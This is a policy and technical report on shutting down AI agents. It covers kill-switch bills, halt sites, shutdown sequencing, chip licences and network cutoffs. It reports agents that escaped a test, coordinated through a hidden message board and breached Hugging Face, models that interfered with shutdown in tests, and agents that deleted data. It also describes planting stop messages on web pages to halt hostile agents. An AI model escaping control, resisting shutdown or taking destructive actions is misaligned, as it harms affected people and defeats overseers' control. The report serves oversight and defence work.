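Even with a clear definition, the order would have come too late. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the research model it had found. If its staff should have recognised a covered incident on 27 June, when they found the agents' message board, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents first took data from Hugging Face. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten the limit to seven days, according to the Office of Rep.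 Ted Lieu. Counting from 27 June, the report would then have been due on 4 July, which would have given the government a week to act before the breach if someone there had read and understood it.

The June case, which concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, fits the bill's criteria less well. Nobody had shown that the model had caused damage, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and a model that obeys a user's prompt is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. A future government with the same concern might have to use export controls instead, which the bill does not change.

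### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Paul thought the mandate too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

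Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The bill would have made little difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could already stop the run and chose not to. It would help more where a company had never built a switch, a common gap for agentic systems in Perez's incident data.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September. The bill is meant to address the problem that many organisations don't know which agents they have. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, write guidance on four tasks: keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, monitoring them in real time, and revoking an agent's access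 at any moment (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to follow the safeguards when they buy or deploy agents, but the safeguards would be voluntary for everyone else.

Of the federal bills, this one deals most directly with agent populations, though the office's summary mentions no government power to order a shutdown. Whoever orders a shutdown, a company must be able to find all its agents to stop them all. The bill's backers include the network security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could expect to sell more if agencies had to find and control their agents.

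None of these bills looks close to passing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill or two other AI safety bills. That same week, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

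### California

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill, and opponents called its requirements technically infeasible (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

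On 18 September 2026, after agents from one of those companies had broken into another, Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, and required nothing of companies immediately. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that they had to consider proposals including having an independent organisation continuously check that a company's switch works, and defining reportable incidents to include loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack". That definition would settle, for state reporting, the question that the House bill leaves open.

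Newsom announced the panel on 23 September in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Its members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and law at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute.

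The resulting report recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the AI. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. California's emergency services office would investigate after every order.

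Unlike the House bill, this plan covers future dangers and provides a way to end the order. Its weakness is that it requires compelling evidence. If officials took that to mean a 75% probability, the stopping rule would justify that threshold only when a wrongful stop did three times as much harm as a rightful one prevented. State law now defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and a stop to prevent such harm will often be worthwhile on much weaker evidence. Because the plan requires officials to use the least restrictive measure, a lower standard could be acceptable for a brief pause.

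CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a backstop for cases where a company refuses to act. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If the 48 hours had started on 27 June, the report would have reached the state 12 days before the breach of Hugging Face.

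Independent organisations would test the models, and the state might assign these evaluators to companies rather than let companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. An evaluator under such pressure might be slow to report that a client's switch had failed a test.

The recommendations require legislation. Newsom promoted them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, but his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will probably decide what happens to them. Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December.

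| Proposal | Must companies have a switch? | Who could order its use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | Not a feature of the shutdown duty | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, above the cost and revenue thresholds | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for revoking agents' access, binding on federal agencies and contractors | Nobody outside the organisation | Introduced 9 September 2026 |
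| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes, for advanced models sold in the US | The company | Fast-track request blocked 16 September 2026 |
| California panel's plan | Yes, with a demonstration | State officials, on evidence of imminent danger | Needs legislation |

### The case for a federal power, and the doubts

Lieu's best argument is the June directive, for which the government had to use a trade rule with no thresholds and no options between doing nothing and cutting off users around the world. With a written procedure, the company would at least know who can issue an order, how to contest it and how long the government has to answer. Lieu compares the power with recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

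His office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut powerful systems down. The poll doesn't show how many voters would trust a government department to use that ability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, expects developers with good controls to move faster and win more customers. If he is right, the best companies will build shutdown switches even without a law, and the law will matter most for companies that see no profit in building them.

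Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The House bill names one official to give the order, but the criticism is fair on the other two points. An order could cover anything from one account to an entire model, and almost anything could count as an unintended goal.

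Stopping a model would also disrupt the services that depend on it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that regulators should concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring the department to consider disruption to infrastructure when writing its rules, and by allowing it to require that companies be able to move users to a backup. But the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat the duty to consider disruption, so the secretary could stop a model without first asking which hospitals use it. Paul's doctors would not need their own switch under the House bill, but their prescription software would still fail if it relied on a model that the secretary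 had stopped.

Testing and secure design do not replace a switch, since the July attack began in a test whose isolation failed. The article is more persuasive about the limits of a switch. It opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A company in that situation couldn't obey a shutdown order, however large the fine. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) also raises the concern that models may one day become sophisticated enough to get past a switch. Scribner found researchers unsure whether people could stop a system built to evade them. California's plan for continuous independent checks would at least reveal a switch that had stopped working, whereas the House bill requires an audit only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order.

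The bill would also miss many models. A developer can't stop copies that other people have downloaded, and one that publishes weights but hosts no models would not be a covered company. The definition doesn't mention nationality, so it would cover a Chinese company with enough revenue from a hosted model. Collecting a fine from that company or inspecting its servers would depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

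Supporters can reply that a power over the largest hosted models is still worth having, since the models in both the June and July cases ran on their developers' own systems. That argument holds as long as the most dangerous agents depend on such models. But an operator whose model has been stopped could switch its agents to an open one. If the open model were nearly as capable, the order would interrupt many harmless users and only briefly delay the agents it was meant to stop.

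## Reducing the number of agents through software

An order to reduce a population takes effect only when someone acts on the systems that run it, and these may belong to several firms. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues point out in the briefing *AI Kill Switches* that the party with technical control over a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Whoever gives the order has to know where the activity originates and whom to contact. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the provider can close the criminal's account, but if an agent has escaped from a test without its operator noticing, several firms may have to act together.

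### Halt sites

Perez lists six places where someone can stop a running agent.

| Halt site | What a stop there achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Operator |
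| The server that runs the agent's program | The program ends | The model, for everyone else; the program may start again elsewhere | Operator or cloud provider |
| The servers that run the model | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls already under way | Model provider |
| The chips | The model loses its processors | Models on chips that people already own | Chip maker or regulator |
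| The power supply | The equipment switches off | Effects on other systems; logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

The July 2026 incident revealed a seventh site, the channel through which agents communicate. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing such a channel leaves all the agents running but makes it harder for them to work together.

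Shutting down one site stops only some of the agents, and Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping several sites at once or sets the order of the steps. Even a single authority with power over all the sites would need a way to communicate with each, a plan for which to stop first and a way to check every one. Operators can do much of this themselves with software, which they can use within seconds on systems they already control, and control over chips and electricity matters most when software fails.

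### Four software methods

The first method is to stop inference. The model's provider can refuse requests from one account or from everyone. An operator that rents a model can stop inference for its own agents by cutting its connection to the provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to make sure they could halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and their communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

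An agent cut off from its model can't plan another step, but its program can still finish the last one. If the model's last instruction was to send 400 emails, the program may send all of them. It may also keep trying to reach the model and resume the task as soon as the model is available again. A business that has prepared a fallback model, as security companies advise, has to block that one too, or the program may switch to it automatically.

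Revoking a credential takes effect at the service that accepts it, so it also cuts off agents that staff haven't found. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. It also warns organisations to include sessions that are already logged in when they assess the damage an agent could do. An agent may keep its access through such a session after staff revoke its key.

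How soon a revocation takes effect depends on when the service checks permissions. If it checks only at the start of a four-hour task, an agent may keep its access for up to four hours. Reid and colleagues recommend a check before every privileged action, and say that a change of permissions must interrupt a task under way. They also warn that an agent without a permission can ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. In the invented shop, if staff revoked only one team's refund credential, that team's agents could pass their refunds to another team.

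Revoking an agent's credentials can also leave its work unfinished. An agent that has charged a customer but not yet placed the order could then neither place it nor refund the customer. An operator can reduce this problem by issuing separate credentials for making payments and for cancelling them, and revoking only the first.

Cutting access to a tool is narrower still. A customer-service agent that loses its payment tool can keep answering questions, but if it also has a web browser and the password to the payment company's website, it can still make payments. Staff should therefore check what an agent can do with its remaining tools and revoke any credentials that let it get around the restriction.

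The last method, ending the program, stops the agent's loop of planning and acting. Many hosting systems restart a crashed program automatically, so staff have to turn off automatic restarts first. Ending a program also erases anything it held only in memory. If it is safe to wait, staff should first save the logs and a copy of the program's current state, since they will need both to find the cause.

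Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on their cooperation. The software that carries out the stop also needs protection. Perez describes an older case, from 2017, in which investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

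### The shutdown sequence

For a full stop, a reasonable order is:

1. Freeze new starts.
2. Revoke credentials.
3. Stop the orchestrators together with their sub-agents.
4. Cancel queued work.
5. Count what remains.

The freeze on new agents comes first because otherwise they would replace the ones that staff shut down. It has to cover every way an agent can start, including orchestrator requests, scheduled tasks, automatic restarts and launches by employees who don't know about the emergency.

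Revoking credentials comes second, after the freeze, because it is faster than finding and ending each agent and limits the harm that those still running can do. If the agents are already doing something irreversible, staff should revoke credentials at the same time as the freeze or even before it. In the shop, revoking them a minute later would allow another 300 refunds, while a population that doubles every 10 minutes would grow by only 7% if the freeze were delayed by a minute.

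Staff have to stop an orchestrator and its sub-agents together. If they stopped only the sub-agents, the orchestrator could treat them as failed and reassign their tasks to others. Sub-agents could also keep working unsupervised if only their orchestrator was stopped.

Clearing a queue makes most sense after the agents have stopped, because running agents keep adding to it. But a queue with a deadline has to be cleared sooner. In the shop, where the payment company would send 400 refunds at 15:00, a second employee should phone the company while the first stops the agents.

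Staff count the running agents last, and if any remain, they go back to the third step. They may also have to repeat the first step, because a surviving agent often means that the freeze did not block every way of starting one.

### How fast a population shrinks

If a population of 1,000 agents doubled every 10 minutes because its agents kept starting others, it could reach 8,000 by OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing agents.

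Let g be the spawn rate per running agent and s the share of running agents that staff stop, both per minute and both acting continuously. A population that starts at N₀ then has this size after t minutes:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − s)t)

It shrinks only if s is greater than g, that is, if agents stop faster than new ones start. Doubling every 10 minutes means that g = ln 2/10, or about 0.069. If staff stop agents at a rate of 0.2 (nominally 20% a minute), the time needed to get from 8,000 back to 1,000 while spawning continues is

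ln 8/(0.2 − 0.069) ≈ 16 minutes.

If staff freeze new starts first, the growth rate g is zero, and reducing the population from 8,000 to 1,000 takes ln 8/0.2, or about 10 minutes, instead of 16. They also have to stop only 7,000 agents. Without the freeze, they would have to stop about 10,700, because about 3,700 new agents would start during the 16 minutes.

| Stop rate per minute | From 8,000 to 1,000 while spawning continues | After a freeze |
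|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never; the population keeps growing | 42 minutes |
| 0.1 | 68 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 0.2 | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |

A freeze on spawning helps most when the operator can stop agents only slightly faster than new ones spawn, or more slowly. An operator that can stop half its agents every minute hardly needs a freeze, but few could be sure of stopping them that fast in an emergency.

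The formula assumes that staff can stop more agents per minute when more are running. This is realistic for a command that goes to every agent, but not for people who have to find and end agents one at a time, or for a service that limits stop requests. Suppose the limit is 300 a minute. When 1,000 agents are running, they start about 69 new ones a minute, so 300 stops a minute are enough to shrink the population. After 21 minutes, the population reaches about 4,300 and new starts also reach 300 a minute. Beyond that size, staff can't shrink it without a freeze or a faster method. With a freeze, they could still end all 8,000 in 27 minutes.

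### Recursive shutdown, expiry and caps

In a recursive shutdown, an orchestrator that receives a stop order passes it to the sub-agents it started, which pass it to any agents they started, and so on. Each agent should wait for confirmation from its sub-agents before it shuts down. This method needs no central list of agents, but an agent that has crashed can't pass the order on, as happened in the shop. If each agent passes on the order successfully 99% of the time, an agent five steps down has about a 5% chance of never receiving it.

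A more robust design keeps a record, outside the agents, of which agent started which. A separate program can then shut down every descendant of a faulty orchestrator directly. The operator must be able to tell individual agents apart, so Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy its own identity. The record usually ends at the boundary between companies. If a sub-agent has hired another firm's agent, the operator has to ask that firm to stop that agent.

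Automatic expiry needs no message, because a separate program ends each agent when its time limit runs out. If the limit is 15 minutes and the freeze holds, every agent that missed the stop order will have been ended within 15 minutes.

Without a freeze, expiry contains growth only if the limit is short enough that each agent starts, on average, fewer than one other before it expires. In the example, an agent starts another every 14.4 minutes on average, so a limit below 14.4 minutes would make the population shrink. With a one-hour limit, the population would still double about every 10 minutes, because most agents would be too young to expire.

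Short time limits interrupt long jobs, and agents that work for hours are now common. An operator could let these agents request more time from a program they can't alter. During an emergency, that program would deny every request, so each agent would shut down when its current time limit ran out.

Population caps limit the damage before anyone reacts. If the platform in the example were capped at 2,000 agents, growth would end after 10 minutes. A stop rate of 0.2 would then bring the number back to 1,000 within three and a half minutes of a freeze. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of sub-agents running at once, the rate of their requests and the resources they use, partly to contain sub-agents that keep running after their orchestrator stops.

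The cap has to apply to the whole platform. If each agent may start up to 16 others, one orchestrator could have 16 sub-agents, 256 below them and 4,096 below those, a total of 4,369 agents, without any agent exceeding its own limit. But if faulty agents use up all the places under a platform-wide cap, useful agents can't start, so an operator may want to reserve some places for essential work and for the agents that staff use to investigate.

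### Choosing which agents stop

A partial cut requires a rule for choosing which agents to stop. Suppose an operator has to reduce 1,000 agents to 400, and 50 are faulty. Ten of these are old orchestrators, and the other 40 are sub-agents that those orchestrators started in the past hour. A monitor flags 90% of the faulty agents and 5% of the others. The operator has marked 400 agents as essential, including 15 of the faulty ones.

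| Rule | Faulty agents still running | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 10 | It spares the old orchestrators that caused the trouble |
| Riskiest first | About 2 | It depends on a monitor that may miss the real danger |
| By lot | About 20 | It ignores everything the operator knows |
| All but essential services | 15 | It exempts agents whose faults could do the most harm |

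Stopping the newest agents first is quick, because starting times are easy to record, and it usually wastes little work. It suits a sudden surge, or a faulty update that affects only agents started since. But in the growth example, it would remove the 7,000 newer agents and leave the 1,000 that started the growth. If the freeze ended before someone repaired them, the growth would resume.

Stopping the riskiest agents first works best in this example because the monitor catches most of the faulty ones. It flags about 93 agents, 45 of them faulty, and the operator picks the rest of the 600 to be stopped at random from the unflagged agents. Stopping only the flagged agents would remove 90% of the faulty ones, whereas a lottery would have to stop 900 agents to remove as many. But the monitor's scores may fit the last incident better than the current one. For example, an agent with access to payments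 may score as riskier than one that writes software, even when the software agent is starting thousands of others.

A lottery treats all owners alike, and nobody can escape it by giving an agent a false starting date or a flattering description. This is valuable on a platform that many companies share. A lottery also works well if the danger comes from the number of agents, as when they overload a server, because stopping any 600 of them would relieve the load. If only a few agents are the problem, they will make up about the same share of the agents left running as they did before.

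Exempting essential services avoids the harm of stopping agents that hospitals or payment systems depend on. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. But an exemption could also protect an agent that has to be stopped. Perez imagines a faulty agent that controls a country's energy supply, diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Teams also have a reason to call their own agents essential. If 700 of the 1,000 agents were labeled essential, the operator couldn't get down to 400 without breaking its own rule.

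The rules work better in combination. The operator could stop every agent the monitor flags, along with its orchestrator and all its descendants, and then stop the remaining agents, newest first, until the number still running reaches the target. Essential agents should have a fallback, such as staff who take over the work by hand, rather than an exemption. If an essential agent has no fallback, the operator could leave it running with fewer permissions and a person watching it.

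Somebody has to settle the shutdown order in advance, because there will be no time to debate it in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises earlier NCSC guidance that organisations should ensure their incident plans cover failures, misuse and loss of control of agents. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

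### Confirming a stop

An agent that has gone quiet may have stopped, but it may also be waiting for a reply, sleeping until a scheduled time or writing to a log that nobody reads. The monitor may also have failed. If a surviving agent acts at random times, on average once every 10 minutes, there is a 37% chance that it will do nothing for 10 minutes and a 5% chance that it will do nothing for half an hour. An agent scheduled to wake at midnight will be silent until then.

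To confirm that agents have stopped, staff need evidence from systems the agents don't control. The cloud provider can list the programs still running, and the model provider can check whether requests are still arriving. Other services can report rejected attempts to use revoked credentials, which show that the credentials no longer work but that something is still trying to use them. Staff can also test revoked credentials themselves and search the scheduling software for tasks that haven't started.

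A stop command takes time to spread, so a count that begins too early will include agents that are about to stop. In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which Perez examined, Microsoft asks developers to state how long it takes to roll back a system or turn off a feature at every endpoint. An operator that had measured this delay would know how long to wait before counting.

If a shutdown misses even a few agents, the population can grow back. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 agents are running in an account that staff have forgotten, where neither the freeze nor the stop order reaches them. If they keep doubling every 10 minutes, there will be 5,120 of them an hour later. In July, OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the research models and found it six days later.

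The EU's AI Act doesn't define the safe state that its stop button must produce. Perez observes that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which sites have stopped and what staff have preserved at each. An operator could write its own definition before an emergency. For the shop's refund agents, a safe state might mean that the cloud provider lists no running programs, the payment company rejects the old credential, the refund queue is empty, and someone has saved the logs.

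### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done in other systems, whichever halt site is used. A bank or payment company carries out an agent's payment instruction whether or not the agent still exists. An opinion article in Gulf News advises businesses to find out whether each such payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Delivered emails can't be recalled, and changes to customer records remain until someone corrects them.

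Other people may also have acted on what the agent did. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has agreed a deal with another company, that company may ship goods, set aside stock or hire subcontractors. Cancelling the deal then means negotiating with a firm that has done nothing wrong. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Halting the agent saves any unsold shares, but buying back the others is slow and costly.

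Operators can make more actions reversible by delaying them. Reid and colleagues propose cancellation periods for high-value deals and mandatory delays for some transactions. Suppose the invented shop had held every refund for 10 minutes. When the platform stopped the agents at 14:07, all of the roughly 2,100 refunds since 14:00 would still have been waiting, and staff could have cancelled the false ones. Honest customers would have waited 10 minutes longer for their money. Delays work less well for customer chats, where waiting even one minute would make the service useless.

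Deletion should have the longest delay. Reid and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database, and an agent that deleted all the emails of a Meta employee who works on AI alignment. Stopping either agent afterwards would not have restored the data. If the software had moved the data to a folder that the agent couldn't empty, a person could have retrieved it.

### Stopping agents that someone else operates

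When a stranger's agent attacks a website, the site's owner controls none of the agent's programs or credentials. But the agent reads the site's pages, so the owner could try to stop it by putting a message there. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, used a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether this works.

The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning sites for security flaws. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. The second page each agent visited contained one of four kinds of message. A run counted as a success if the agent halted as soon as it encountered the message, before doing any harm. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent had already refused the task on its own.

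They also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2, to see whether the messages would stop those as well.

| Message on the page | Harmful runs halted, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Direct order to stop | 46% | 1% |
| Legal notice citing computer-misuse laws | 23% | 2% |
| Text optimised on a small model | 4% | 48% |
| AutoGuard, a message selected through repeated trials | 47% | 22% |

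AutoGuard did best, though its lead over a direct order was tiny. It halted 98% of harmful runs by agents that used Grok-4.3 and could also see images of the pages, but results varied widely between models. Averaged over the four kinds of message, agents on GPT-5.2 halted in 46% of runs and agents on Gemma 4 in only 9%. The method is weakest when an attacker expects it and instructs the agent in advance to ignore such messages. In that case, AutoGuard succeeded 16% of the time and a direct order 8%.

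Even these figures are upper bounds, because the message always reached the agent in the experiment. A real agent might never open the page, or its program might cut the message out. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents halted, not whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded.

The damage to harmless agents is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit a site and 10 of them are malicious. At the measured rates, AutoGuard would halt about five of the malicious agents and cause about 560 of the 990 harmless ones to fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. A direct order would disrupt about 770 of them. For most sites, the harm would outweigh the benefit unless an attack was under way.

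Lee and colleagues suggest showing the message only on pages where an agent could do serious harm, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. In the longer run, they would prefer a shared protocol for sites to state limits that agents must respect. Such a protocol would bind only agents whose operators had built it in, so a site's own servers would still need to be able to block the others.

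If a site owner can identify the operator, a better option is to ask it to use its own controls. Hugging Face couldn't do this in July because it couldn't identify the operator. According to Professional Security, the NCSC advises organisations whose agents contact other people's systems to make it as easy as possible for those people to see where the activity comes from.

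## Cutting off chips, networks and electricity

Software controls are no help if the operator refuses to use them, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems. Other parties can then try to stop the agents by disabling the chips that run the model, cutting network connections or switching off the electricity. These measures need less cooperation from the operator, but they also stop many agents that aren't at fault.

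| Measure | Who controls it | Likely delay | Who else loses service | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to renew a chip's licence | Whoever issues the licences, such as a regulator | Hours or days, until the current licence runs out | Everyone whose work runs on the chip | No working prototype |
| Block a network address | The owner of the system under attack, or a network company | Minutes | Anyone who shares the address | In everyday use |
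| Isolate a data centre from the internet | The data centre, or all the companies that connect it | Minutes with the data centre's help, otherwise unpredictable | All its customers | Technically simple, but legal powers are untested |
| Cut grid power | Utility or grid operator | Legal proceedings first, then as long as the backup power lasts | All its customers | Possible, but backup generators can keep the agents running |

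### Licences that run out

Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. He instead proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run, an arrangement known as a deadman's switch.

An earlier version appeared in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the general scheme, in which a small processor on the chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator renews from time to time. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. A government could enforce export controls after a sale by refusing to renew the certificates of smuggled chips.

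A single checking circuit gives an attacker a single target, so Petrie would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block works in the same way:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
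4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts a small circuit that the chip can't do without, such as one that adds numbers or routes data.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend on unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

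He suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips. But long licences slow an emergency stop. Suppose chips run at full speed and apply for renewal when they have used half their allowance.

| A full allowance lasts | First chips stop after a refusal | Last chips stop | Longest outage that stops no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
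| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3.5 days |

The second and fourth columns are identical because a missing licence has the same effect whether the authority refused it or a cable broke. An authority that wants to stop agents within half an hour must therefore accept that any outage longer than that will also stop harmless agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared working credentials within 26 minutes of first obtaining its data, so even one-hour licences would have been too slow. Lapsing licences are better suited to dangers that last for weeks, or to chips that nobody can find.

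### A licence refused by mistake

A licence covers a chip, whatever runs on it. If an authority wrongly refused to renew the licences for a cloud provider's chips, an online shop's refund agents and a hospital's scheduling agents could lose access to their model in the same minute. The provider would have at least three and a half days to get the mistake fixed if licences lasted a week, but only 30 minutes if they lasted an hour. A new licence would make the chips work again.

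Ordinary accidents could have similar effects. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so after a blackout every chip would need a new licence before it could work, perhaps while the network was still down. As a fallback, he suggests sending the licences by satellite or carrying them to the site on storage devices.

The authority's signing keys are a more serious weakness. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of independent parties to sign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a related open research question: how to protect an off-switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut off other AI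 systems.

If chips need a licence signed by three of five members to keep running, three absent members cause a shutdown, whereas the same absences would block a kill switch that needs three votes. Some proposals would require every participating government's approval, so any one government could halt the chips by doing nothing. Ansari notes that nobody has built such a system or settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

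The penalty for a lapsed licence can also be milder or harsher than a halt. Under a RAND design that Ansari describes, chips would drop to 1% of their normal performance. A provider whose chips could serve 8,000 agents would then have capacity for about 80. That might be enough for staff to save logs and finish urgent work, though a dangerous agent could be among the 80. Another design would blow tiny fuses inside a chip that detected physical tampering, so a false alarm would destroy the chip.

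None of this is available yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. He put chip off-switches on the third step, plausible but without a working prototype, and suspending a cloud account on the first. He cites the 2024 think-tank report's estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie had earlier proposed a faster route that uses the security hardware already in chips, but considers it more vulnerable to physical attack.

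The political obstacle may last longer than the technical one. Ansari expects many states to reject chips that a foreign authority could disable, because that authority could do so in any dispute.

A proposal from October 2026, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, calls for chip makers to switch to chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. The aim is to pause training for about ten years, and agents could keep running throughout. Under the proposal, the chips could also be set to run only approved models. If they checked approval regularly, withdrawing a model's approval could stop it everywhere without stopping the others.

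### Cutting network connections

The owner of a system under attack can block the source address of the traffic within minutes, but the agent keeps running and may return from another address. The address may also reveal little about the agent's location. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project, and stopped all related evaluations. They could do this because they were monitoring their own system. An outside victim would have seen only the address of a Tor relay, and blocking it would also have blocked other Tor users.

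Isolating the whole data centre goes further, because its agents can no longer reach anyone outside. If the operator cooperates, its staff can disconnect every line in the building. Otherwise, an authority has to approach each company that carries the site's traffic, and one missed connection may be enough for the agents to continue. If six companies connect the site and each independently has a 90% chance of complying within a day, the chance that all six do so is 53%.

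According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Britain's NCSC wants operators to be able to cut agents off from the network and from their model, because stopping an agent's own process may not be enough. This interim advice is dated 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will later replace it.

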